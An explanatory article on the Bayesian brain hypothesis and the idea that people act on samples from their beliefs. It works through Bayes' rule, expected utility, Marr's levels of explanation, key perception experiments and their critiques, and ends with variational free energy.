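# The Bayesian brain hypothesis and decisions as samples from changing beliefs

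## Beliefs as probabilities, and choices based on them

The Bayesian brain hypothesis is a proposal in psychology and neuroscience about how people perceive and decide under uncertainty. It holds that the brain combines its expectations with what it senses, roughly as probability theory prescribes, to form beliefs that vary in strength. A further hypothesis holds that people act on one or a few random samples from these beliefs instead of computing the best choice, so the same person may well choose differently when facing the same problem twice.

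Both hypotheses use the vocabulary of Bayesian decision theory. Thomas Bayes's essay on probability appeared in 1763, Pierre-Simon Laplace developed the idea into a system, and Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave the theory its modern form in works of 1931 and 1937. Ramsey and de Finetti emphasized subjective probability, as Rescorla recounts in *Bayesianism* (2024). A subjective probability is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly someone believes something. If a bent coin lands heads 30% of the time but Mary thinks it is fair, the objective chance of heads is 0.3 and her subjective probability is 0.5. The theory began as an account of how a rational agent should reason, and only later did cognitive scientists try it as a description of how people do reason. The two uses are easy to confuse because the mathematics is the same.

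### From prior to posterior

A traveller can reach the airport by a bridge or a tunnel, and each morning one of them is faster. Based on past trips, the traveller gives a probability of 0.4 to the hypothesis that the bridge is faster today and 0.6 to the hypothesis that the tunnel is. These probabilities, assigned before seeing new evidence, are called the *prior*.

Then a traffic report on the radio mentions a queue at the tunnel. This is evidence that the bridge is faster, but it isn't conclusive, because the queue may have cleared or the station may be repeating old news. Suppose the station broadcasts such a report with probability 0.7 on mornings when the bridge is faster and 0.2 on mornings when the tunnel is faster. Each number is a *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. The two likelihoods need not add up to 1, because each is the probability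 of the report under a different hypothesis.

Bayes' rule turns prior and likelihood into the *posterior*, the probabilities of the hypotheses after the evidence. In the notation of Griffiths (2024), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, h is a hypothesis, d is the data, and the upright bar means "given":

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ [P(d | h′) × P(h′)]

The denominator sums the numerators for every hypothesis under consideration, so the posterior probabilities add up to 1. The numerator is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for the bridge and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the tunnel. Their sum is 0.40, so the posterior is 0.28/0.40 = 0.7 for the bridge and 0.12/0.40 = 0.3 for the tunnel.

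Counting mornings gives the same answer without the formula. Out of 100 mornings, the bridge is faster on 40, and the station reports a queue at the tunnel on 28 of those. The tunnel is faster on the other 60, and the station reports a queue there on 12 of those. The station therefore reports a queue on 40 mornings in total, and the bridge is faster on 28 of them.

Only the ratio of the likelihoods affects the posterior. If the station reported much less often and the two probabilities were 0.07 and 0.02, the posterior would still be 0.7. The posterior can then serve as the prior for the next piece of evidence. A second report with the same likelihoods, if it were independent of the first, would raise the probability for the bridge from 0.7 to about 0.89.

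A strong prior can outweigh quite good evidence. In Rescorla's standard example, John takes a blood test for a disease that 2.5% of people have. The test gives the wrong result for 5% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it. John tests positive, but the posterior probability that he has the disease is only about 0.33, because so many more people are healthy than sick that false positives outnumber true positives. Someone who concludes from the positive result that John is probably ill has neglected the base rate.

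The traveller's calculation relies on an account of how reports come about. The state of the roads determines which route is faster, and the station then mentions a queue or doesn't, depending on that state. With probabilities added, this account is a *generative model*, an internal model of how hidden causes produce what someone senses. Running the model forwards produces reports. Inference runs it backwards, from a report to the state of the roads. Griffiths gives the example of working out another person's goal. In the model, people first adopt a goal and then act on it, and an observer who sees only the actions infers the goal.

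The classic argument that beliefs should obey the rules of probability is about betting. Suppose a traveller gives a probability of 0.7 to the bridge being faster and 0.5 to the tunnel being faster, though only one of them can be. The traveller should then consider 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the bridge is faster, and 50 cents a fair price for a similar ticket on the tunnel. Buying both would cost $1.20 and return only $1. A similar argument supports updating beliefs by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Rescorla notes that both arguments have critics, some of whom doubt that being exposed to a sure loss is always irrational. Both arguments concern how people should form beliefs and don't establish whether brains work this way.

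### From belief to choice

Nothing so far determines which way the traveller drives. For that, Bayesian decision theory adds *utility*, a number for how much someone wants an outcome. Utility need not track happiness, since a person can want an outcome because it is fair or honourable and be no happier for it. The expected utility of an action A with two possible outcomes, C and D, is the average of their utilities, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the person takes that action:

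EU(A) = P(C | A) × U(C) + P(D | A) × U(D)

*Maximizing* means choosing the option with the highest expected utility under the whole posterior. If the traveller cares only about being on the faster route, that route is worth 1 and the slower one 0. The bridge then has an expected utility of 0.7 and the tunnel 0.3, so the traveller takes the bridge. Ma, Kording and Goldreich (2023) observe in *Bayesian Models of Perception and Action* that when only being right matters, maximizing means picking the most probable hypothesis.

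The choice can change with the utilities, even if the beliefs stay the same. Suppose the bridge takes 30 minutes longer than the tunnel when it is the slower route, but the tunnel takes only 10 minutes longer than the bridge when the tunnel is slower. The expected delay is now 0.3 × 30 = 9 minutes by the bridge and 0.7 × 10 = 7 minutes by the tunnel. A maximizer who dislikes every lost minute equally takes the tunnel, while still believing that the bridge is probably faster.

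The rule for choosing can also vary while belief and utility stay fixed. Suppose that on many mornings, the traveller who only wants the faster route believes with probability 0.7 that the bridge is faster. A traveller who maximizes takes the bridge every time. A traveller who instead draws one hypothesis at random each morning, with a chance equal to its posterior probability, and acts as if it were true, takes the bridge about 70% of the time. The textbook by Ma and colleagues lists sampling from the posterior, in a parenthesis, as the alternative to maximizing.

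This makes it hard to infer beliefs from choices. Someone who always takes the bridge might give it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Someone who takes it on 70% of mornings might hold a belief of 0.7 and sample from it. They might equally be a maximizer with a belief of 0.95 who is too distracted to think on six mornings out of ten and tosses a coin instead, choosing the bridge deliberately on four mornings and by chance on three more, on average. An experimenter who sees only the choices has to assume a choice rule before inferring a belief, or find another measurement that separates the belief from the choice rule.

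Some philosophers and economists deny that rationality requires maximizing expected utility, and Bayesians disagree about how to define expected utility. In studies of how people actually choose, though, maximizing serves mainly as a benchmark. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, describe it as the standard assumption in Bayesian analyses of decision making, an assumption their own sampling account drops.

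### Three levels of explanation

People are not aware of multiplying 0.7 by 0.4, which raises the question of what it would mean for a brain to "do" the traveller's calculation. Most of the argument about Bayesian models is about what kind of claim they make, and the usual way of answering that comes from the vision scientist David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the first chapter of his book on vision, Marr asked what it takes to understand a supermarket cash register.

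The computational level describes what the machine computes and why. The machine adds, and addition is the right operation because it alone meets all the expectations shoppers and shopkeepers have of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. How the machine gets its answer makes no difference at this level.

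The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and how the machine represents numbers. Most registers add decimal digits from right to left, carrying as they go. A machine that worked in binary would produce the same bills by different steps. The last level, implementation, concerns the physical mechanism. A child adding on paper may follow exactly the same procedure as the register, but with a pencil instead of wires and transistors.

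Marr also argued that the levels constrain one another only loosely, so each puzzle has to be explained at the level where it arises. The afterimage from staring at a light bulb is mainly explained by physical mechanisms. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent box that seems to flip between two orientations. Explaining the flips by neurons alone would leave out an essential fact, that the drawing has two equally good three-dimensional interpretations.

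At the computational level, the traveller's problem is to get from a prior and a report to a posterior, and the right answer is 0.7. Many procedures would reach it, such as multiplying and dividing, or recalling past mornings with such a report and counting how often the bridge was faster. Rescorla stresses that no theory of how neurons might carry out such inference needs the figure 0.7 to be written anywhere in the brain; in current theories, neural activity encodes probabilities implicitly.

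Griffiths places Bayesian models of thinking at the computational level, meaning that they describe a problem and its ideal solution. Where people's answers match that solution, any proposed mental process has to produce the same answers. Psychologists have more often wanted to explain the process itself, and much of the early dispute came from confusing claims about the ideal solution with claims about the process.

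The complaint does not rest only on a misreading, however. In *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, Cooper and Peebles (2015) argue that a purely computational account is hard to test, because any mismatch with behaviour can be blamed on memory limits, lapses or some other imperfection in the process. They cite simulations that Cooper, Yule and Fox published in 2003. Volunteers learned to diagnose virtual patients by asking about symptoms, and the researchers tried to reproduce their behaviour with three models: one Bayesian, one that built up associations between symptoms and diseases, and one that tested hypotheses one by one. All three reproduced the main effects once the researchers added imperfections to each (a bias towards confirming questions in the Bayesian model, noise in the associative one and a fading memory in the third). Cooper and Peebles add that a purely computational account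 makes no predictions about response times, which are among psychology's main measurements.

The hypothesis that people act on samples is about the algorithm the mind uses, unlike the computational claim that their beliefs approximate a posterior. Evidence that people's average answers are close to the Bayesian ones supports the computational claim, but it is compatible with many algorithms besides sampling. Proposals like this one follow a strategy set out in *Bridging Levels of Analysis for Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (Griffiths, Vul and Sanborn, 2012), which is to treat statisticians' procedures for approximating Bayesian inference as candidate accounts of mental processes.

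### Why exact inference is out of reach

Statisticians need such procedures because Bayes' rule is easy to apply to two routes but quickly becomes unmanageable in larger problems. The sum in its denominator has one term for every hypothesis, so the work grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses, and that number grows rapidly when hypotheses are made of parts that can be combined.

Suppose the traveller wants to know why the roads jam. Two variables, say rain and delays, can have three causal structures if causes may not run in a circle: rain causes delays, delays cause rain, or neither affects the other. *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, gives the number of possible structures for larger sets of variables.

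| Variables | Possible causal structures |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 543 |
| 5 | 29,281 |
| 6 | 3,781,503 |
| 7 | 1,138,779,265 |

At a thousand structures a second, a brain would need about an hour to evaluate every possible structure for six variables and thirteen days for seven. Grouping objects is also hard. Vul and colleagues point out that there are over 100,000 ways to divide just ten objects into groups. Other problems have infinitely many hypotheses, such as working out the structure of a sentence when the grammar's rules can apply repeatedly. When the hypotheses form a continuum, the sum becomes an integral, often one that nobody can calculate directly.

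Inference on any realistic scale has to be approximate, both in statistics and in the brain. Griffiths names the two families of methods that researchers typically use for complex models. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior and uses that instead. Sampling methods, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, draw hypotheses at random so that each appears roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

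*Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) shows that approximation does not, in general, make Bayesian inference tractable. Its example is finding the most probable combination of true and false hypotheses, given some observations and a network of dependencies among the variables. This task is NP-hard, which means, roughly, that computer scientists expect no method to solve every case of it in a feasible time. Finding a combination whose probability is close to the best is also NP-hard, as is finding one whose probability passes a fixed threshold, for any threshold between 0 and 1. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) notes that computing posterior probabilities by sampling is also intractable in general.

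These results are about worst cases, and approximate methods often run fast and give good answers in practice. Kwisthout and colleagues attribute this to the problems people try the methods on, which happen to be easier. For instance, if the network of dependencies is nearly a branching tree, even the exact answer to their example can be computed in a reasonable time. A theory that the brain approximates Bayesian inference, by sampling or otherwise, therefore has to specify what structure in everyday problems makes the approximation fast enough to use.

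## What the Bayesian brain hypothesis claims and how it has been tested

In the 1860s, the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that seeing depends on "unconscious inference". The light that reaches the eye is compatible with many different scenes, so the visual system must infer which one is there, without the person noticing. *Motion Illusions as Optimal Percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) describes his view as the idea that percepts are best guesses about the world given sensory data and past experience. Bayesian statistics later made this precise by defining which guess is best and how much past experience should count.

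By 2004 there were enough experiments for a stronger proposal. In *The Bayesian Brain*, Knill and Pouget (2004) described the "Bayesian coding hypothesis" that the brain represents sensory information as probability distributions. This goes beyond Helmholtz's idea of a single best guess, because a distribution also carries information about how far to trust that guess.

People now use the phrase "Bayesian brain" for at least three claims:

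- **Behaviour:** people's judgments are close to the ones Bayes' rule would give.
- **Uncertainty:** the brain keeps track of how uncertain its information is, and uses this when it forms a judgment.
- **Algorithm:** the brain reaches its judgments by applying Bayes' rule to a prior and a likelihood.

The claim about behaviour can be true when the other two are false. A traveller who has learned by trial and error to take the bridge when a queue is reported at the tunnel may choose just as a Bayesian would, without holding any probabilities. Another traveller might have graded beliefs but combine them without using Bayes' rule, for instance by averaging them.

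### Combining sight and touch

When someone looks at an object while holding it, their eyes and fingers each give an estimate of its size. Both estimates are noisy, so they usually differ a little. In *Humans Integrate Visual and Haptic Information in a Statistically Optimal Fashion*, Ernst and Banks (2002) tested how people combine the visual and haptic (touch) estimates.

Suppose that the noise in each sense is independent and bell-shaped, and that no size is more probable than another beforehand. The most accurate combination is then a weighted average, in which each sense counts in proportion to its reliability. Reliability is 1 divided by the variance, σ², which measures how widely a sense's estimates scatter. With V for vision and H for touch:

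S = w_V × S_V + w_H × S_H

w_V = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_H²), and w_H = 1 − w_V

The combined estimate is more reliable than either sense alone, with a variance of σ_V² × σ_H² / (σ_V² + σ_H²).

Suppose a ridge looks 58 mm tall but feels 52 mm tall, and the estimate from touch has four times the variance of the estimate from vision. Vision gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2, so the combined estimate is 0.8 × 58 + 0.2 × 52 = 56.8 mm. Its variance is 0.8 times that of the visual estimate. If the two senses were equally reliable, the combined estimate would be 55 mm, with half the variance of either.

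With a flat prior, Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood from vision by the likelihood from touch, which gives a curve that peaks at the weighted average. The experiment therefore tests how people combine two pieces of evidence, but not how they use prior expectations.

Ernst and Banks used a mirror, stereo glasses and two force-feedback devices to set the visible height of a ridge separately from the height felt by the thumb and index finger. Four observers examined two ridges in turn, for one second each, and reported which was taller. In some sessions they used only vision or only touch, so that the researchers could measure a threshold for each sense, roughly the height difference that observers judged correctly 84% of the time. The threshold for touch was about 8.5% of the standard height of 55 mm. For vision, it was 4% with a clean image and 20% with the noisiest one.

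Since variance is proportional to the square of the threshold, the weights can be calculated from these figures in advance. Vision should get a weight of about 0.82 with the clean image and about 0.15 with the noisiest. When the observers then saw and felt ridges of conflicting heights, their judgments moved from the seen height towards the felt height about as much as the formula predicts. None of them noticed the conflicts. Their thresholds when using both senses were also close to the predictions. The amount of visual noise changed at random between trials, so the weights must have adjusted within each one-second presentation.

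The researchers had no parameter left to adjust once they had measured each sense alone, which makes the experiment unusually good evidence for the claim about behaviour. But it tested only small conflicts between the senses, with seen and felt heights never differing by more than 11%. Ernst and Banks suggest that with larger conflicts the nervous system might discount one of the senses.

The result also doesn't show which algorithm the brain uses. The brain could have one population of neurons for vision and one for touch, with each neuron responding most to a preferred height. If it multiplied the two patterns of activity point by point, the product would peak closer to the peak of the sharper pattern. Ernst and Banks point out that the brain could arrive at the right weighting this way without calculating a variance.

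### Reaching under a learned prior

*Bayesian Integration in Sensorimotor Learning* (Körding and Wolpert, 2004) tested whether people use priors by giving them one to learn. Ten people slid a finger 20 cm across a table towards a target. They couldn't see their hand, only a cursor that represented it. At the start of each movement, the cursor disappeared and shifted sideways by a random distance, on average 1 cm to the right, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.5 cm. Halfway to the target, the cursor flashed up for a tenth of a second as a sharp dot, a medium cloud of dots or a wide cloud. On some trials it didn't reappear. People saw where they had ended up only on trials with the sharp dot.

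Someone who senses a shift of 2 cm should conclude that the real shift was probably smaller. A shift of 1.8 cm that looks slightly too big is more probable than a shift of 2.2 cm that looks slightly too small, because shifts near 1 cm are more common. The best estimate is again a weighted average, this time of the prior's mean and the sensed shift:

estimate = w × 1 cm + (1 − w) × sensed shift, where w = σ_sensed² / (σ_sensed² + σ_prior²)

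If the flash is as uncertain as the prior, w is 0.5 and the estimate is 1.5 cm. If blur doubles the standard deviation of the sensed shift, w rises to 0.8 and the estimate falls to 1.2 cm.

Körding and Wolpert compared this with two simpler strategies. If people corrected fully for whatever they saw, they would land on target on average, however blurred the flash. If they instead learned a fixed mapping from what they saw to how far to correct, they could learn it only on the sharp-dot trials, so they would lean towards 1 cm equally in every condition. People leaned more towards 1 cm the more blurred the flash was. Without a flash, they pointed 0.97 cm to the left of the target on average, close to the 1 cm needed to correct for the average shift. Six other people practised with shifts that clustered around two values 4 cm apart, and their errors fitted a two-peaked prior, with peaks an estimated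 4.8 cm apart.

The effect of blur is relevant to the claim about uncertainty as well as the one about behaviour, because a mapping that ignores uncertainty would not produce it. Körding and Wolpert claim only a qualitative match. They had no separate measure of people's visual uncertainty and had to infer it from the same errors the model was meant to explain.

Duffy, Igan and colleagues (2021), in *On Bayesian Integration in Sensorimotor Learning*, reanalysed the data trial by trial and rejected the Bayesian conclusion. They object that averages can hide a cruder strategy, because a person who just copies the last shift they saw will also correct by 1 cm on average. They found that, on trials without a flash, people leaned towards the shift they had seen most recently, and they detected no influence from the average of all earlier shifts. They also concluded that people relied more on the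 flash when it was blurred, the opposite of the Bayesian prediction.

The reanalysis's conclusion seems stronger than its evidence supports. Late in training, the average of all earlier shifts hardly changes between trials, so a regression has little chance of detecting its influence. The standard error on that estimate was very large. If people had copied the last shift, they would have corrected by an extra 1 cm for every extra centimetre in that shift. They corrected by an extra 0.29 cm, on top of a constant correction of about 0.69 cm. They seem to have relied on a learned average, with some bias towards recent experience.

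The result about blur depends on a measure that is easy to misread. Duffy and colleagues related the position of the flash to where the cursor would have ended up if the flash had been accurate. Someone who corrected perfectly for the flash would end on target wherever it appeared, so a weak relation could mean that people used the flash more. But Duffy and colleagues report the same conclusion with other measures, including the finger's final position. Other researchers closely repeated the experiment with seven people and found the original pattern, but they also averaged over trials, so their repeat doesn't answer the objection to averaging.

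### Illusions as good guesses

Weiss and colleagues started with known mistakes people make in judging motion and looked for assumptions under which those mistakes would be reasonable.

Someone watching a straight edge move behind a small hole can tell how fast it moves at right angles to itself, but not how fast it moves along its own length. Neurons early in the visual system respond to small patches of the image and face the same problem, so the brain has to combine measurements from several edges. The motion people perceive can then depend on an object's contrast and shape. A thin rhombus moving horizontally appears to move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast. A fat rhombus moving the same way appears to move horizontally at both contrasts.

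The model assumes that measurements are noisy and that slow motions are more common than fast ones. The edges of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so they are consistent with nearly the same range of velocities. The measurements are precise enough to single out the true velocity at high contrast, but not at low contrast, where the prior favours the slower velocities in the range, which are diagonal. A fat rhombus has edges in very different directions, so they determine the motion fairly well even when the shape is faint.

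Weiss and colleagues' model had one free parameter, the ratio of the noise to the width of the prior, which they set by hand for each experiment. They showed three observers a series of faint rhombuses from thin to fat, and the model closely fitted the directions the observers reported. More impressively, no value of the parameter would have let the model predict that people would be more accurate about thin rhombuses than fat ones, or about faint rhombuses than high-contrast ones. The model also reproduced, at least roughly, several illusions that other laboratories had measured. In one, faint stripes seem to drift more slowly than bold ones, which may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

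How slow a faint pattern looks depends mainly on its contrast relative to the other pattern, and hardly at all on their overall contrast, which the simple model doesn't predict. The evidence for the prior is also indirect. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that their only evidence that slow motions are more common was the success of the model that assumes it.

Hassan and Hammett (2015), in *Perceptual Biases Are Inconsistent with Bayesian Encoding of Speed in the Human Visual System*, measured the perceived speed of low-contrast patterns in dimmer and brighter displays and concluded that the biases they found don't fit a Bayesian account. In some experiments, low-contrast patterns also seem to move faster than high-contrast ones when the stripes pass quickly, which a prior that favours slow motion can't explain by itself. Weiss and colleagues discounted an early result of this kind because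 the original experimenter had failed to reproduce it, but others have since reported the same effect.

### Whether a Bayesian model can fail

The argument from results like these to a Bayesian brain has roughly four premises:

1. In a range of tasks, people's judgments match those of a Bayesian model.
2. The match counts as evidence, because the model could have failed.
3. The tasks are representative, so people are close to the Bayesian answer in general.
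4. The best explanation is that the brain represents uncertainty and applies Bayes' rule.

Duffy and colleagues dispute that the Bayesian model matches behaviour. Jones and Love (2011) and Bowers and Davis (2012) made the better-known criticism that such a match proves little. A Bayesian model contains a prior, a likelihood and often a utility, and a researcher who can choose all of them after seeing the data can fit almost any behaviour.

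Part of the problem is simple algebra. Suppose someone gets a reward only for picking the true hypothesis, and the size of the reward depends on which hypothesis it is. A maximizer picks the hypothesis with the largest value of

P(d | h) × P(h) × U(h)

where U(h) is the utility of being right about h. Only the product matters. A traveller who doubles the prior odds on the bridge makes the same choices as one who cares twice as much about being right when the answer is the bridge. No number of choices can separate the two, unless the experimenter controls either the prior or the reward.

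According to *The Explicit-Bayes Hypothesis for Cognition* (Xue and Rahnev, 2026), Griffiths, Chater, Norris and Pouget replied to Bowers and Davis in 2012 that Bayesian inference is a framework for explaining why cognition is the way it is, not a falsifiable hypothesis about algorithms. A particular model with a particular prior can still be falsified, even if the framework cannot.

This is a fair description of how scientists use frameworks, but it weakens the argument above. If no result could count against the framework, good fits are only weak evidence for it. The evidence has to come from models whose parts researchers fixed or measured beforehand. Cue combination meets this standard best. The reaching experiment comes next, since Körding and Wolpert imposed the prior but had to infer the sensory noise. The motion model depends more on an assumed prior, although its predictions about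 which shapes mislead people hold for any setting of its parameter.

Researchers can also tie the parts of a model to each other. Zhang and Stocker, in *Prior Expectations in Visual Speed Perception Predict Encoding Characteristics of Neurons in Area MT*, accept that Bayesian accounts of speed perception are hard to validate because they are so flexible. They therefore assumed *efficient coding*, which means that the brain encodes common values more precisely than rare ones. The prior then determines the noise, so a modeller can no longer adjust the two separately. The constrained model still explained people's judgments of speed, and it also accurately described how neurons in MT, a brain area that processes motion, respond to different speeds. A prior chosen merely to fit the judgments would not be expected to match the neurons.

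### Where people depart from the Bayesian answer

Cue combination and reaching may be tasks that suit people. Rahnev and Denison argued in 2018 that people's perceptual decisions are often suboptimal. The usual reply is that being Bayesian doesn't guarantee being optimal. Someone can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still get poor answers if their prior doesn't match the environment or they misjudge how noisy their senses are. This is correct, but it brings back the flexibility problem, because a modeller can blame any error on a wrong prior.

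It helps to look at tasks where the experimenter hands people the prior and the likelihood. In an urn task, people know what mix of coloured marbles each of two urns contains and how probable it is that the experimenter picked each urn. They see one marble and say how probable it is that it came from urn A. A convenient way to analyse their answers uses log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two hypotheses:

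log [P(A | d) / P(B | d)] = α × log [P(d | A) / P(d | B)] + β × log [P(A) / P(B)]

Bayes' rule is the case where α, the weight on the evidence, and β, the weight on the prior, are both 1. Gershman's textbook chapter, also titled *The Bayesian brain*, uses estimates from a meta-analysis to show that people update in the right direction but not far enough. Both weights are below 1, and α is much further below 1 than β.

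Singletary, Gottlieb and Horga (2024), in *The Parieto-Occipital Cortex Is a Candidate Neural Substrate*, found the same with pictures in place of marbles. Participants learned the prior probability that they were in a portrait gallery or a landscape gallery, saw one picture from it, and learned how uneven the gallery's mix of portraits and landscapes was. They then used a slider to report the probability that they were in a given gallery, and accurate answers earned more money on average. The 23 people in the main analysis gave the evidence a weight of 0.50 and the prior a weight of 0.66, even though the researchers had excluded people who performed poorly in a practice session.

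With these weights, the traveller who should believe with probability 0.7 that the bridge is faster would believe it with probability 0.59. Participants still did not ignore Bayes' rule. Every participant used both the prior and the evidence, and when the researchers told a separate group to average the two numbers, that group gave a clearly different pattern of answers.

One explanation for the shortfall is that changing one's mind takes effort. Gershman's chapter works out what a person should do if the cost of a new belief grows with its distance from the prior. The best compromise is

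new belief in h ∝ P(d | h)^(1/(1 + λ)) × P(h)

where λ is the price of updating and ∝ means "proportional to". With λ = 0 this is Bayes' rule. With λ = 1 the evidence gets a weight of 0.5, the figure that Singletary and colleagues measured. But the formula leaves the prior at full weight, and their participants underweighted the prior too, so the cost of updating can't be the whole explanation.

Other errors look worse for the hypothesis because they go in the wrong direction. A prior should pull estimates towards itself, and it often does. For example, people's judgments of line length and sound duration drift towards the average. But Gershman's chapter also lists judgments that move away from what people should expect. Although larger objects tend to be heavier, people judge the smaller of two objects with the same mass to be heavier. Their judgments of orientation can also move away from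 the most common orientations.

Efficient coding can explain this kind of repulsion. Suppose the brain encodes upright lines precisely, because they are common, and tilted lines more coarsely. A noisy signal from a slightly tilted line then fits a wider range of more tilted lines than of more upright ones, so the average of these candidates is more tilted than the line itself. The prior pulls the estimate back towards upright, but this pull can be too weak to cancel the shift.

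Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation of Probabilities*, give a formula for the two effects and use it on a famous finding about risk. People tend to treat a 10% chance as if it were larger and a 90% chance as if it were smaller. Write J(p) for the precision with which the brain encodes a probability p. When noise is low and p is not close to 0 or 1, the average error is approximately

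d/dp [1/J(p)] + [1/J(p)] × d/dp [log prior(p)]

The first term pushes estimates away from values that the brain encodes precisely, and the second pulls them towards common values. In the strict form of efficient coding that Tong and colleagues consider, the square root of J is proportional to the prior. The push is then exactly twice as strong as the pull, so estimates move away from common values overall. A third term matters near 0 and 1, where estimates can only err inwards.

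If precision is highest near 0 and 1, estimates move away from both ends, which produces the familiar distortion. Tong and colleagues found this U-shaped pattern of precision, using a fitting method that assumed no particular shape, in data from 86 people who judged percentages of coloured dots, 75 who priced gambles and 153 who chose between gambles. They then showed 26 people displays in which the percentage of dots clustered around two values. Strict efficient coding predicts that estimates move away from both clusters, but people's estimates moved towards them. The prior had adapted within a session, while the precision of the encoding kept its U shape.

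Efficient coding accounts for errors that seemed to contradict the Bayesian view, but the strict version that explains repulsion in orientation predicts errors in the wrong direction for percentages. A theory that lets the prior and the encoding vary separately can predict errors in either direction, which again raises the objection that it could fit anything. But Tong and colleagues' flexible model also did better than its rivals on data not used to fit it, where a model that was merely flexible would tend to do badly.

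### Whether the algorithm uses Bayes' rule

The last premise moves from what people do to how they do it. In *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), Rescorla defends a version of this step, arguing that when a Bayesian model explains behaviour successfully, there is good reason to believe that it describes real mental states and processes, at least approximately. The obvious objection is that different processes can produce the same behaviour, as they did in the three models of diagnosis that Cooper and Peebles cite. Ernst and Banks's suggestion that the weighting could arise without any calculation of variances also supports this objection.

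Xue and Rahnev propose to test this directly. Their *explicit-Bayes hypothesis* is that the algorithms of cognition explicitly use Bayes' rule. They leave aside whether cognition is Bayesian in Marr's computational sense. A model that applies the rule counts as explicitly Bayesian even if its prior or its assumptions about rewards are wrong. Representing uncertainty isn't enough, since many models do that in some way. For each task, researchers fit both explicitly Bayesian models and models that don't use the rule. The hypothesis gains support if an explicitly Bayesian model fits best and loses support if another model does.

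Two models could describe how a person judges whether a briefly flashed pattern belongs to category A or category B. An explicitly Bayesian model computes the posterior probability of each category and compares the two. A simpler model checks whether the evidence exceeds a threshold. If conditions never change, a well-placed threshold gives exactly the same answers as Bayes' rule, so the experiment can't distinguish the models. Xue and Rahnev therefore suggest testing judgments of tilt with four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast, for a total of 64 conditions. Bayes' rule specifies how the answers should change across all 64, so a model with a fixed threshold has many chances to make a wrong prediction.

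The main tests so far have used people's confidence in their decisions. The *Bayesian confidence hypothesis* is that when people say how sure they are of a perceptual decision, they report the posterior probability that it is correct. Li and Ma tested this in 2020 with decisions among three options, and found that confidence was best explained by the difference between the posterior probabilities of the two most probable options. This implies that people should feel surer when the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 than when they are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, although the chance of being right is the same. The result contradicts the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, but the difference is itself calculated from posteriors, so it would be odd to count the result as evidence that people don't compute them.

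Xue and Rahnev favour a more radical alternative that has no posteriors, in which people base confidence on the strength of the sensory evidence alone. They cite three comparisons of the two kinds of model, including one they published with Medha Shekhar in 2024, and the models without Bayes' rule did better in all three. They describe these findings as preliminary. The tests are also about how people report confidence, and someone could use Bayes' rule to make a decision but a cruder method to say how sure they are of it. Still, Bayesian models have had their best results with simple perceptual judgments, so poor results there are awkward for the explicit-Bayes hypothesis.

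Even repeated failures would not count against the idea that people choose by sampling, because some sampling models are not explicitly Bayesian by Xue and Rahnev's criterion, although their designers built them to approximate Bayesian inference. A sampler can move between hypotheses by comparing two at a time, and visit each roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, without calculating that probability.

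## Free energy as approximate inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston built a theory of the brain on variational inference, the alternative to sampling that fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. Kenny (2026) writes in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* that Geoffrey Hinton and collaborators had realized that approximate inference in machine learning amounts to minimizing a quantity with the same form as the free energy of physics. In *A theory of cortical responses*, Friston (2005) proposed that the activity a stimulus evokes in the cortex is the brain's attempt to minimize that quantity. He later extended the theory from perception to action.

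### What free energy measures

Work on free energy usually writes o for an observation and s for the hidden state of the world behind it, in place of the d and h used for Bayes' rule above. Let q(s) be the brain's current belief, which can be any distribution over the possible states. *Variational free energy* is

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

E_q is the average over states, weighted by their probability under q, and ln is the natural logarithm. The joint probability p(o, s), the numerator of Bayes' rule, is the prior times the likelihood.

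It takes three steps to see why anyone would want to minimize this. The joint probability also equals the posterior times the overall probability of the observation, p(s | o) × p(o). Substituting that gives

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s | o) − ln p(o)]

The last term is the same for every state, so averaging leaves it alone and it can come out of the brackets:

F = E_q[ln (q(s) / p(s | o))] − ln p(o)

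The average that remains is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. So

F = KL(q || posterior) − ln p(o)

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals the posterior. The other term, −ln p(o), is the *surprise*, which is larger when the observation is less probable under the generative model. Changing the belief q does not affect the surprise, because the observation has already happened. Free energy F is therefore lowest when q equals the posterior, and its value there is the surprise.

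F is useful because it can be calculated without the posterior, which avoids the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule. The calculation requires only the prior, the likelihood and q, and the average over q is manageable if q is simple enough.

For the traveller who hears about a queue at the tunnel, the joint probabilities are 0.28 for the bridge and 0.12 for the tunnel. Before the traveller has revised anything, q is still the prior, and

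F = 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.28) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.12) ≈ 1.11

At the posterior, both ratios are 2.5, so F = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92. This equals −ln 0.4, the surprise at a report that the station broadcasts on 40% of mornings.

| Belief that the bridge is faster | Divergence from the posterior | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (prior) | 0.19 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 (posterior) | 0 | 0.92 |
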